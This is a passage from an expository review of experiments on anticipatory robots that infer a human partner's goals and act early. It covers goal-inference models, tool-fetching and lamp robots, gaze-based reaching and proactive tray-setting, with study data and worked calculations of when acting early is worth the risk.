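| People, without | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction more than doubled the probability the model gave the correct gem at the start, when help saves the most time, but made almost no difference by the end. The model's probabilities correlated closely with people's, both when there was an instruction (0.97) and when there wasn't (0.93).

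These figures overstate how much a working robot could learn by watching. The participants and the model saw the robot's moves as well as the person's, and the robot in the animations was already following the right plan. A robot that doesn't know the goal can't learn it from its own moves. In one example, the people who had no instruction caught up with those who had one only when the robot unlocked the blue door.

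Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests are more realistic because the robot had to help. They wrote 30 puzzles in which a simulated person made some moves and then gave an often ambiguous or incomplete instruction. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the moves. Plan lengths are relative to standard CLIPS, which stops updating its probabilities once it starts to help.

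| Evidence | Probability of correct gem | Plan length, robot stops updating | Plan length, robot keeps updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and instruction | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 1.15 |

The robot that never heard the instruction needed a plan 68 percent longer if it acted on its first impression, but only 15 percent longer if it kept watching. When it kept watching, it did better than the robot that heard the instruction but ignored the moves. In 25 simulated household problems, such as setting a table for an unknown number of people, the penalty for missing the instruction fell from 30 percent to 3 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

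I would not read the 15 percent as the whole price of acting early, since it leaves out the benefit.

All the robots waited while the simulated person made her first moves, so none gained an advantage in the comparison by starting early. The person was also cooperative. She followed the joint plan until the robot's behaviour looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful, then continued alone.

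A robot that waits for a command still has to infer what the person needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested robots that took the instruction literally, and these robots' plans were about 55 percent longer than those of CLIPS. When the person asked for one red key but needed two, only CLIPS fetched both.

GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that saw a picture of the grid, gave the correct gem a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants and 0.25 for guessing. It often misread which gem was behind which door. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) later gave 20 such problems to newer models, with the grid written out as text. GPT-4o identified the person's goal in 85 percent of problems when given seven worked examples, similar to the 80 percent achieved by 52 students. With only the two examples the students had, it identified the goal in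 50 percent.

### Replanning on a guess that may be wrong

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had already tested with real people whether a robot should change its whole plan based on such a guess (*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*). In an online game, each of 196 participants worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks from a map as fast as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, but others needed both at once.

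Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when it became unworkable. The reactive robot replanned each time the participant reached a task. The predictive robot used the participant's path to estimate which task she was heading for, assigned her that task first, and recomputed the best division of the remaining tasks while she was still moving. Unlike CLIPS, it acted on the single most probable goal. For half of the participants, the researchers replaced its estimate with the task the participant was actually heading for.

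Liu and colleagues made the participant's figure move along a curve, partly so that the predictive robot would make mistakes. That robot was wrong about her goal 27 percent of the time but still finished 0.47 seconds sooner than the reactive robot, in rounds that averaged less than 18 seconds. The robot that knew her true goal finished 0.69 seconds sooner than the reactive one.

People rated the error-prone predictive robot 0.91 points above the reactive one on a seven-point scale, averaged over questions about fluency, trust, capability and similar qualities. They rated the robot with perfect knowledge 1.44 points above the reactive one. The pattern did not differ detectably between the questions, so trust seems to have risen with the other ratings. Hoffman and Breazeal had not found this in their experiment.

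Mistakes did little harm in this game, because a robot that had set off for the wrong task only had to turn round, and it replanned as soon as her path no longer fitted its guess. *MindZero* (2026) describes a block-building task in which helping towards the wrong goal and then changing course can carry a large penalty. The same error rate could easily cancel the gain in that task.

### If the person doesn't plan like the model

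All three models assume that people mostly choose efficient moves. Ying and colleagues found that the inference could go wrong if a person stood idle for a few extra steps. CLIPS tolerates more inefficiency because it averages over 33 values of β and four sets of costs, which differ in how much the person minds doing things herself. In one puzzle, though, the person's moves were so inefficient for her real goal that CLIPS inferred the wrong gem and confidently gave the wrong help.

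Some evidence suggests that people plan for the pair. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, two people moved an object one after the other, and the first chose the path that was shorter overall, even when this made her own part longer. But a shorter path also takes less time. Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by letting both partners drag objects at once. Pairs tended to choose the nearer target even when it meant more dragging in total. They also tended to act together when one person could have done the job alone in about the same time.

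People still preferred the nearer target when a single tap moved the objects, so that distance no longer affected time or effort. This held as long as the objects' positions were conspicuous. A robot that expects its partner to minimise joint effort would misread some of these choices. It might infer from a person's wish to do a job together that the job needs both of them.

### If the goal isn't on the list

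CLIPS considers every goal on a list, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks. If the person wants something that isn't on the list, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the robot can assign a high probability to a goal she doesn't have.

In simulated cooking sessions, Ghose and colleagues' robot, which combines actions with stated preferences, made 1.9 unhelpful moves per session when it had a list of the 30 recipes and 4.9 when a language model had to propose recipes. A robot that used actions alone made 2.1 with the list and 11.8 without it, though it used a different method in each case. Using actions alone was therefore nearly as good as using both sources when the list was available, but much worse when it wasn't. Proposing goals also takes time. In three trials with a real arm, the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, nearly as long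 as an action such as fetching the eggs takes.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoided listing every possible goal by training a neural network on many examples. Its assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals, and infers the design from what they build. It cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158 and also significantly reduced real players' actions. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. However, houses have many regular patterns to learn from, and a misplaced block is easy to remove.

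### If the person isn't counting on the robot

The joint plan also assumes that the person expects the robot to do its share. Someone who has forgotten about the robot, or doesn't trust it, goes to get the key herself. A robot that expects to get the key itself may take her detour as evidence that she wants a different gem.

Some models go further and assume that the person chooses her moves to inform the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that in certain tasks such a choice can reveal the goal in a single step, if the robot expects her to choose this way. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot expects this wrongly. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who is teaching it would walk on the grass if that were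 allowed, so if she keeps to the pavement, the robot concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion could be wrong if she is just going somewhere, because she might have taken the pavement anyway.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any task where both partners want the same outcome, a robot that mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching never does better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior. In data from 60 people, the robot that expected teaching did no better than the one that didn't, even with people who were trying to teach. They didn't teach in quite the way the model predicted.

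Silence raises a similar problem for an anticipatory robot. In the 2023 model, a person speaks at the start with probability 0.95 if her plan includes a job for the robot, and 0.05 if she needs no help. Under that model, silence alone would raise the probability of the green gem in the puzzle above from 0.25 to 0.86 before she took a step, and the robot would stay put. In CLIPS, she is equally likely to speak under every plan, so her silence doesn't change the probabilities. Which version is right depends on what she is used to. If she is used to a reactive robot, she has learned to ask for help, so her silence probably means that she needs none, but if she is used to an anticipatory robot, she may be silent because she expects it to bring the key.

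## A simulated factory where the robot fetches the next tool

CLIPS and similar models infer a person's plan by assuming that she acts efficiently. When a person and a robot repeat the same job many times, the robot can do without that assumption and track what usually comes next. Hoffman and Breazeal built such a robot for their 2007 experiment.

The experiment used a video game in which a player and a robot called Symon build carts. Each cart has a floor, a body, two axles and four wheels. The player carries the parts to a workbench, which holds at most two pieces, one of which may be a half-built cart. Symon fetches the tool that joins the two pieces: a welder for the body, a rivet gun for the axles, and one of two wrenches for the wheels, depending on their colour. It carries one tool at a time and has to put each one back in its own place.

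Symon can work out which tool joins any two pieces, but it doesn't know how to build a cart or in what order the player will bring the parts. It can see the workbench only when it is standing there, so if it leaves to fetch the wrong tool, it can't find out until it comes back.

The reactive version of Symon waits at the workbench until it sees two pieces that fit together, and only then fetches the tool. It keeps the tool until the next part arrives, because the next job often needs the same one. Hoffman and Breazeal also considered a simpler reactive robot that returned each tool immediately, but in their experiment they compared the anticipatory version with the better one, which keeps the tool.

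### Counting what came next

For each arrangement of pieces on the workbench, the anticipatory Symon counts how often each tool turned out to be the next one needed. If n(x) is the count for tool x, its estimated probability is:

P(x) = (n(x) + 1) / (the sum of n + 1 over all the tools)

The added 1, called a Laplace correction, keeps a tool that hasn't come up yet from having a probability of zero. With four tools and no observations, each has a probability of 0.25. If the player has put down the floor and then the body on four carts in a row, the probability of the welder after a floor is 5/8, or about 0.63.

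Symon then compares the expected durations of its options, which are to fetch a tool, return the one it is holding, swap it for another, or wait. Each duration covers the time until Symon has done the job that the player's next part requires, including any time spent correcting a wrong guess.

This example of such a decision uses two tools and invented distances. The floor is on the workbench and Symon is holding nothing. The welder is 50 units from the workbench, the rivet gun is 60 units from it, and the tools are 40 units apart. Moving one unit takes one unit of time, as does picking up, putting down or using a tool. The player's next part will arrive in 40 units of time.

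If Symon fetches the welder and the player brings the body, the job takes 102 (2 × 50 + 2). If the player brings an axle instead, Symon has to take the welder back, cross to the rivet gun and return with it, so the job takes 254 (3 × 50 + 40 + 60 + 4). If Symon waits, it always fetches the right tool but starts 40 later, so the job takes 142 with the welder and 162 with the rivet gun.

The table gives the expected durations when the player has brought the body after the floor on every cart so far.

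| Carts so far | Probability of welder | Fetch welder | Fetch rivet gun | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 178 | 198 | 152 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 153 | 223 | 149 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 140 | 236 | 147 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 132 | 244 | 146 |

Symon waits on the first two carts and fetches the welder early from the third onward. Compared with waiting, fetching early saves 40 if the guess is right and loses 92 if it is wrong. By Horvitz's rule, fetching early is therefore better when the probability that the guess is right exceeds 92/132, or about 0.70.

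All the utilities here are durations, so a designer can calculate them from the factory's layout without having to guess how annoying a mistake is. But this also means that Symon treats a wrong tool only as lost time.

### The parameter h

The 40 units in the example are what Hoffman and Breazeal call *h*, the assumed time until the player's next move. A larger h raises the penalty for waiting, so Symon acts at a lower probability. The threshold for fetching the welder is 1 − h/132. If h is 10, the threshold is 0.92 and Symon acts early only after twelve consistent carts. If h is 80, the threshold is 0.39 and Symon fetches the welder on the first cart, when the two tools are still equally probable.

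Symon doesn't measure h. Hoffman and Breazeal set it by hand, and Hoffman later described the robot as having a "risk-aversion parameter". They tried several values in the full factory, with a simulated player who always brought the body after the floor:

| h | When Symon first fetches the welder early |
|---|---|
| 10 | It behaves like the reactive robot |
| 100 | Trial 16 |
| 250 | Trial 5 |
| 500 | Trial 1 |

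The formulas for fetching assume that the player's part will be on the workbench when Symon gets back. If she is slower than that, Symon waits with its tool, and fetching early saves less time than predicted. Setting h very high is therefore as much a choice to take risks as an estimate of how slow she is.

Symon also waits for more trials when the player is less predictable. With h at 250, it waited for 12 trials with a simulated player who brought the body 70 percent of the time and an axle 30 percent of the time, compared with 4 for the consistent player.

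The layout of the factory also affects when it is worth fetching the next tool early. In another simulated case, Symon was holding the rivet gun and the player always brought a wheel next. From the second trial, Symon's best choice was to put the rivet gun away early, which helps whichever other tool is needed next. Even after 31 trials, fetching the wrench on the same trip was not worth the risk, because of where the tools were and how long a mistake would take to correct. When Symon was holding the welder and regularly needed the rivet gun next, swapping the two became the best choice on the sixth trial.

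Hoffman and Breazeal thought that h should ideally vary by situation and that the robot should learn it. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes a system, RAPIDDS, that learns something close to this. It estimates how long a particular person takes on each task and where she tends to move, and updates both estimates after every round. In early rounds it varies who does what so that it can learn how she does tasks it would not otherwise give her. In a study with 32 people, it produced more efficient and more fluent teamwork than systems that didn't adapt, and people preferred it. RAPIDDS divides up the tasks itself, whereas Symon has to adapt to an order that the player chooses.

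### Symon with real players

In a pilot run with an experienced, consistent player, the time per cart stayed at about 27 seconds (800 frames at 30 frames per second) with the reactive robot but fell to about 22 seconds (650 frames) with the anticipatory robot.

Hoffman and Breazeal then recruited 32 people at MIT. Each person built ten carts with one version of Symon and was told to build them as fast as possible. The researchers left five people out of the performance analysis because of broken rules, inattention or technical failures, leaving 14 with the reactive robot and 13 with the anticipatory one. Hoffman (2007), in *Ensemble*, his doctoral thesis, gives the times in frames, which convert to these averages in seconds:

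| | Reactive | Anticipatory | Significant at the 95% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's best cart | 36.4 | 31.0 | Yes |
| Mean of ten carts | 47.5 | 41.1 | No |
| Tenth cart | 39.4 | 34.4 | No |

The anticipatory robot's advantage was between 13 and 15 percent on all three measures. The mean and the tenth cart varied more from player to player than the best cart did, so a study of this size couldn't rule out chance for those two. But a player's best cart is the least typical of the ten. It shows what a pair could achieve when the robot's predictions fitted the player's habits, rather than what the player could expect on an ordinary cart.

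The two robots differed more clearly in timing. Concurrent motion was higher with the anticipatory robot (0.322 against 0.227). Functional delay, summed over a whole cart, averaged 311 frames (about 10 seconds) with the anticipatory robot and 437 frames (about 15 seconds) with the reactive one. In the second half of the session, the delays were 205 and 432 frames, so the anticipatory robot kept improving while the reactive one hardly changed.

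All 32 people filled in a questionnaire with seven-point scales. Those with the anticipatory robot gave it 5.0 for seeming committed to the team's success, while those with the reactive robot gave it 2.8. Nobody had told them the study was about anticipation, yet many of those with the reactive robot complained that it didn't predict what they would do. One said it "seemed more like an assembly tool than a team member". Several people with the anticipatory robot wanted it to anticipate more, for instance by getting the first tool before any part was on the workbench.

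Trust, by contrast, was high in both groups, so people evidently found the reactive robot dependable even though they didn't see it as much of a teammate.

### Players who changed their methods

Hoffman and Breazeal attribute the weak result for mean times partly to players who kept changing the order in which they built the cart. Symon keeps separate counts for each arrangement on the workbench, so a new order can create arrangements for which it has no counts and no basis for favouring any tool. Symon can also predict the wrong tool for a familiar arrangement if the player now follows it with a different part, because old counts weigh as much as new ones.

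In the two-tool example, suppose the player brings an axle after the floor on the first three carts and then switches to the body. On the fourth cart, Symon fetches the wrong tool, the rivet gun. It then waits on the next eight carts and doesn't fetch the welder early until the thirteenth. The real session lasted only ten carts.

Some players experimented because their times were much slower than the best time anyone had achieved, which was shown on the screen, and they concluded that their own method was at fault. In fact, that time was possible only with a robot that had already adapted. Others noticed that the robot's behaviour had changed and tried different orders to find out why. In those cases, Symon's early moves made the player less predictable, which made Symon's predictions worse.

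Several players said they would have done better if they had known the robot was learning from them. The simplest remedy is to tell people that it is. Hoffman and Breazeal also suggest giving recent moves more weight, so that the robot recovers sooner when someone changes their method. But a single unusual cart would then disturb the predictions more.

### The lamp AUR

Hoffman and Breazeal next tested anticipation on a physical robot, AUR, the desk lamp with a jointed arm mentioned earlier. *Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2010) describes the experiment in full. A person stood at a workspace with three boards, each with four small doors. A printed sheet showed her which door to open next. Behind it was the name of a colour, and AUR had to shine that colour on that board. She could direct the lamp by holding her hand near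 the board and saying "Go", then naming the colour. Each person practised two sequences of eight such steps, attempting each sequence ten times.

AUR predicts the next board from the last three steps. The prediction counts towards the evidence AUR needs before it moves, so its sensors have to supply less, but the prediction alone isn't enough. In one test sequence, the lamp at first responded only when her hand came within 20 centimetres of the board. After eight consistent repetitions, it responded at 60 centimetres. AUR also learned to associate its own positions with colours, so if one board always needed blue, it increasingly turned blue there without being told.

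AUR wastes less movement on a wrong guess than Symon, the factory robot, because it keeps watching and can turn back after a brief movement. Symon can go all the way to the wrong tool before it detects the mistake.

Of the 33 people in the study, 15 worked with a reactive version of the lamp and 18 with the anticipatory version. All the differences in this table were significant:

| | Reactive | Anticipatory |
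|---|---|---|
| Mean time per sequence | 141 s | 116 s |
| Mean time, second half of the attempts | 131 s | 98 s |
| Best sequence | 118 s | 84 s |
| Share of time the person was idle | 46% | 36% |
| Delay before the lamp moved | 4.8 s | 3.7 s |

Anticipation therefore improved mean times here, which it had not clearly done in the factory. The printed sheet probably helped, because it gave everyone a fixed order that the lamp could learn to predict. People also had twenty attempts instead of ten. Some of the gain may have come from people working faster, since Hoffman and Breazeal suspect they felt pressure to keep up with a lamp that was visibly getting faster.

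Trust averaged 5.4 with the anticipatory lamp and 4.9 with the reactive one, again not a significant difference. Hoffman and Breazeal suggested that people expect little of robots, so even a reactive one scores well if it works reliably. They proposed letting each person try both versions.

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different robot in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*. They asked 18 people to build a seven-layer tower of coloured bricks from memory, with some of the bricks out of reach. A small wheeled robot brought the distant bricks either on request or unasked, and in a third condition people worked alone. Two thirds preferred the robot that brought bricks unasked. The researchers reported no significant difference in trust, which averaged 6.5 for that robot and 6.2 for the one that waited for requests.

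Bringing bricks unasked also didn't save time compared with bringing them on request. People were fastest when they worked alone, probably because they didn't have to wait for the robot. A nearby operator controlled the robot throughout, although participants believed the operator was only monitoring it. The study therefore shows how people respond to unrequested help, but it doesn't test their response to a robot's own prediction errors.

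### Blaming oneself

Some people who worked with the anticipatory lamp enjoyed it. *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2008) quotes one who felt relieved when the lamp did what they were about to ask for. Others worried that they were holding the lamp back. One wrote, "I am obsolete", and another wrote that the robot was better than they were.

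To check this impression, the researchers gave an independent judge all 54 written comments in random order, without saying which lamp each was about. Hoffman reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of comments:

| The comment... | Reactive (24 comments) | Anticipatory (30 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| was self-deprecating | 1 | 9 |
| blamed the person for problems | 3 | 8 |
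| blamed the robot for problems | 12 | 5 |
| credited the robot with success | 1 | 9 |

These are small numbers from a single judge, and the researchers hadn't set out to look for self-blame, but the pattern makes sense. With the reactive lamp, the person spent much of her time waiting and could easily blame the lamp. Once the lamp had learned the sequence, delays were more likely to come from her forgetting a colour. Hoffman and Breazeal suggest that people may need to feel more accomplished than the robot they work with. If so, a robot that anticipates well could make the work faster and more fluent while making the person feel worse about her own part.

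## A smoothie robot that reaches before the customer speaks

AUR learned a sequence by repetition, so it could predict only people who repeated the same actions. A customer choosing fruit for a smoothie may never order the same drink twice, but she usually looks at a fruit before she asks for it. Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that starts reaching for a fruit based on those glances.

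The customer wore eye-tracking glasses and sat across from a robot arm, with a menu of twelve fruits in front of her. She ordered five fruits, one at a time, by saying something like "Could I have papaya". The arm picked up each one and took it to a blender. A reactive version of the robot moved only after it heard the request.

### From glances to a prediction

The robot's predictions came from a classifier that Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015), in *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, had trained on people making toy sandwiches. In thirteen pairs, one person asked for fifteen ingredients, one at a time, and the other put them on the bread. The recordings gave 276 usable requests. For each ingredient the customer had looked at, the classifier used four features:

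- how many times she glanced at it
- how long the first glance lasted
- how long she looked at it in total
- whether it was the last ingredient she looked at

From these features, the classifier learned to separate the ingredients people went on to request from the ones they only looked at. Total looking time was the most informative feature. The classifier picked the right ingredient 76 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for simply choosing the last ingredient the customer had looked at. Its correct predictions came on average 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke.

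### How far the arm goes

The smoothie robot received about 30 gaze readings a second, and the classifier turned them into predictions, each with a confidence. The robot kept the last fifteen predictions, about half a second's worth. The newest had a weight of 1, the one before it 0.75, the one before that 0.56, and so on. The robot added up the weighted confidences for each fruit and chose the fruit with the highest total as its target. If all the confidences are equal, one or two stray readings can't change the target, but three in a row (a tenth of a second) can.

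Above a confidence of 0.36, the robot planned a path to the fruit but did not move. Above 0.43, it carried out part of the path, and it went further the more confident it was. At a confidence of 0.5, for example, it would cover half of the path and store the rest. If the prediction held, it could then cover half of what was left. At 0.8, the first move would take the arm four fifths of the way.

Huang and Mutlu made the robot wait for the customer's request before grasping a fruit, so that it could recover from errors more easily. Its confidence in its prediction determined only how far the arm reached beforehand. When the customer spoke, the robot compared her request with its target. If they matched, it finished the movement, and if not, it stopped and planned a new path from where it was. The reach is a preparatory action even if the arm goes the whole way, because an open gripper above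 the wrong fruit hasn't changed anything on the table.

Both thresholds are averages from the sandwich data. The 0.36 threshold is the average confidence of correct predictions when they first appeared, and the 0.43 threshold is the average confidence wrong predictions had reached by the time the customer spoke. The thresholds therefore reflect how confident this classifier tends to be. Unlike Horvitz's threshold, they don't depend on how much harm a mistake does, so they would be the same for a robot that handed out knives.

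### What the early reach saved

Huang and Mutlu analysed the results of 24 people, each of whom ordered one smoothie from each version of the robot. The anticipatory robot grasped the fruit 6.29 seconds after the request on average, and the reactive one took 8.80 seconds. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of that size. The anticipatory robot's average breaks down like this:

| Prediction | Requests | Seconds from request to grasp |
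|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 5.40 |
| Wrong, but a neighbouring fruit | 27 | 6.8 |
| Wrong by more than that, or no prediction | 26 | 8.06 |
| All wrong or missing | 53 | 7.41 |

(The 6.8 follows from the other averages.)

The robot predicted the customer's choice of fruit correctly 55.8 percent of the time, far above the 8 to 13 percent expected from guessing but well below the 76 percent for sandwich orders. In eight requests, the customer looked at nothing on the menu before speaking, and in another eighteen, the tracker recorded looks only at fruits the customer didn't order. In these cases, the customer may have chosen during the previous request. Huang and Mutlu report 77.5 percent accuracy for the remaining requests, but their counts give 67 out of 94, or 71 percent.

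The tracker was also imprecise. When people looked at a fruit and named it, before the ordering began, the system identified the right one 81 percent of the time, and most of its errors were one place off. Because the robot only reached toward the predicted fruit, an error of one place still left its arm close to the right one, so these wrong predictions still saved about two seconds.

The robot didn't lose time on average when its predictions missed by more, either. Huang and Mutlu don't explain why, but the arm had probably left its resting position and was already somewhere near the fruit. After a wrong prediction, the robot had nothing to put back or clean up, and it took only 0.52 seconds to start towards the right fruit, compared with 0.48 seconds for the reactive robot, which also had to plan a path.

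The clock started when the customer spoke, so if the moving arm made her hesitate before ordering, the measured time would not have included that delay.

### When a wrong prediction would lose time

The average time to grasp is

accuracy × time if right + (1 − accuracy) × time if wrong

which here is 0.558 × 5.40 + 0.442 × 7.41, or 6.29 seconds. To find the break-even point, replace the 7.41 with an unknown t and set the total equal to the reactive robot's time:

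0.558 × 5.40 + 0.442 × t = 8.80

At this accuracy, the average gain would disappear if a wrong prediction took about 13.1 seconds, which is 5.7 seconds longer than it did.

In Horvitz's terms, a right prediction gained 3.4 seconds over waiting, and a wrong one gained 1.4 seconds instead of the loss expected under his formula. If only time mattered, the robot should have moved on any prediction, but its threshold of 0.43 made it more cautious. A lower threshold might have saved more time, but weaker predictions would probably have pointed further from the right fruit, and the arm would have made more useless movements in front of the customer.

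The result changes if the robot is also allowed to grasp the fruit. Suppose a customer thinks for long enough that the arm reaches the fruit before she speaks, and that grasping early saves one more second when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the arm needs eight seconds to put the fruit back, let go and move clear.

| | If right | If wrong | Average at 55.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
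| Wait | 8.8 s | 8.8 s | 8.8 s |
| Reach | 5.4 s | 7.4 s | 6.3 s |
| Reach and grasp (invented) | 4.4 s | 15.4 s | 9.3 s |

The extra second raises the break-even point to 14.4 seconds, but a wrong grasp takes 15.4, so grasping early is now slower on average than waiting. It would be faster only if the robot's predictions were right more than 60 percent of the time. The robot can also reach and stop. Compared with that, grasping saves one second when the prediction is right and loses eight when it is wrong, so it saves time on average only when accuracy is above 8/9, or about 89 percent.

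Wrong guesses do more harm when the robot pours, and the harm grows as the blender fills. Suppose each fruit takes 15 seconds to get into the blender, and the robot tips one in before the customer asks. A correct guess saves her 15 seconds. After a wrong one, the robot has to empty the blender and fetch all the earlier fruits again, which loses 15k seconds if k fruits were already in it. Pouring early therefore saves time on average only if the probability of a correct guess is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 with one fruit in the blender, 0.75 with three and 0.8 with four, without counting the wasted fruit. Choosing the ingredient next to the right one doesn't help either, because neighbors on the shelf, such as salt and sugar, can taste very different in a smoothie.

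### Being read

On a seven-point scale, people rated the anticipatory robot 5.1 for being aware of what they intended to choose, and the reactive one 3.9. The anticipatory robot didn't score significantly higher on intentionality, which covered how conscious and intelligent it seemed (4.7 against 4.5).

In interviews afterwards, eight people said they preferred the anticipatory robot because it seemed efficient and took the initiative, while two preferred the reactive one. The questions were open-ended and the other fourteen people did not state a preference, so these counts don't show what the whole group preferred.

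The two dissenters had different reasons. One saw the arm move in the opposite direction from the fruit they wanted, and thought it shouldn't have moved before they spoke. Better predictions would have removed most of that complaint. The other was bothered that the robot tracked their gaze, and said it "almost felt kind of freaky" that it could nearly guess what they wanted. A more accurate robot might well have bothered this person more.

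In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) found some support for this second reaction. In two online experiments with 335 and 536 people, participants read a short description of a robot called Ellix. Those told it could detect thoughts found it eerier than did those told it could detect emotions. Grundke and colleagues had expected this because people are used to others seeing their feelings and have practice hiding them, but have no such practice with thoughts. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people judged a robot more harshly when it understood their sarcasm than when it missed it. However, participants only read about Ellix, and a robot that reads thoughts is a more alarming idea than one that notices which fruit a customer is looking at.

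Huang and Mutlu didn't measure trust, and perceived awareness is no substitute for it, since the person who found the robot freaky was sure it was aware and liked it less for that reason. The study doesn't show whether people would rely on this robot more than on the reactive one, or whether one reach in the wrong direction would put them off for the rest of the order.

The customers also had nothing else to do. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, 2015), a robot handed people dishes from a drying rack. When the receiver was busy with a second task, the proactive robot gave the best team performance but the poorest user experience. The reactive robot was slower but more pleasant. A third version slowed down or paused, as people do for a busy partner. It was as pleasant as the reactive robot and got more done. When pairs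 of people unloaded the rack, the givers most often paused after picking up a dish, holding it ready in front of them and letting the receiver decide when to take it.

### If she hasn't decided yet

One smoothie customer said that the arm reached for what they were looking at "before I even made a decision". A robot that predicts choices from gaze can start moving before the customer has chosen, and its movement may then affect the choice.

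In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tested this with 99 people and the same model of arm. Each person looked at three bins of unfamiliar candy and could keep a piece from one of them. After five seconds, the arm moved towards the bin the person's gaze suggested they liked most, moved towards the one it suggested they liked least, or stayed still. Then buttons lit up and the person chose.

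The movements didn't significantly change people's choices, but with 33 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Some of the comments suggest there was one. One person felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and picked a different candy from the one they first had in mind. Another briefly considered switching when the arm moved to the candy they wanted, but kept their choice to make the robot's job easier. After the arm had moved towards the least-liked bin, people's gaze predicted their choice much less well until shortly before they pressed the button. Newman and colleagues took this as a sign that people had started deciding again, a kind of delay that Huang and Mutlu's clock would not have recorded.

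Their results also show a limit on how early a robot can start. When the arm had to move, the gaze predictor was right only 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A version of the 2015 classifier, retrained on the new data, reached 90 percent accuracy, but only about a second and a half before the button press. Waiting for the more reliable prediction therefore gives only a small head start to an arm that needs almost nine seconds per fruit.

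### Gaze together with a command

Newer robots interpret gaze with general-purpose models that process images and text, so they don't need a classifier trained on sandwich orders. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to infer from a person's gaze what they want done on a table-top, and the robot then does it autonomously. The system is meant for assistive care, where looking at something can replace a spoken command.

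*EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze to complete a command. A person wearing smart glasses says something like "Give me that driver" while glancing at one of several screwdrivers. One model picks the frame that best shows what she meant from the glasses' video, which has her gaze marked on it. A second model controls the robot's arms using that frame and a more detailed instruction. Across three tasks, which also included pointing at muffins and tumblers, the robot completed 48.6 percent of trials, while robots given only her words completed fewer than 7 percent.

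The person spoke in all three tasks. If neither her words nor her behaviour express a request, the robot stays idle. It lacks the smoothie robot's head start, but it doesn't reach for a screwdriver just because she looked at one.

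## A tray-setting robot and who decides when it helps

The smoothie robot started reaching early but waited for the customer to speak before grasping. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that completed whole steps of a shared task, and varied only what made it start.

Eighteen people each sat across a table from a PR2, a two-armed robot, and laid out food trays with it. Some trays needed four objects in four places, and others six objects in two places. A printed picture showed the person the finished tray. The person wasn't allowed to touch anything in a zone near the robot, the robot couldn't enter a zone near the person, and both could use the middle of the table. One object always started in the robot's zone, so the robot had to do at least one step.

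Everyone worked with the robot in three modes:

- On request, it did one step each time the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"
- After a delay, it did a step only when the person seemed to be having trouble.
- Unprompted, it did a step whenever it could do one without conflicting with hers.

Baraglia and colleagues call the second mode reactive and the third proactive. Unlike the reactive robots described so far, their "reactive" robot waits for a pause instead of a command or a finished step.

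### Predicting the next state of the tray

In all three modes, the robot used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that estimates the probability of each next state from the current state and the possible actions. A state was an arrangement of the objects, and an action moved one object to one place. The robot had the finished tray's layout as its goal and assigned equal probability to every order of steps that led there.

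Suppose a tray still needs a saucer, a cup that goes on the saucer, and a spoon. The saucer has to come before the cup, which leaves three possible orders. If these are equally likely, the saucer comes first with probability 2/3, because two of the orders start with it. After two steps, the tray holds the saucer and spoon with probability 2/3, and the saucer and cup with probability 1/3.

In the delay mode, if neither the saucer nor the spoon reached the tray within the predicted time, the robot treated this as a sign of difficulty and did a step itself. In the unprompted mode, it looked for a step that didn't conflict with what the person was already doing, such as fetching the saucer while she reached for the spoon. In the request mode, she decided when the robot helped, but it still chose which object to move.

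### More help, but not much faster

| | On request | After a delay | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's steps, four-object tray | about half | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Robot's steps, six-object tray | about half | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| People who ranked it first | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| People who ranked it last | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Setting either kind of tray took longer when people had to ask the robot for help than when it helped unprompted. The evidence is weaker for the four-object tray, because there was no significant difference in time when all three modes were tested together. People also spent more time idle when they had to ask, because they waited to see which object the robot was going for before starting on something else. Some of the idleness was their own choice, since a few people made the robot do every step it could.

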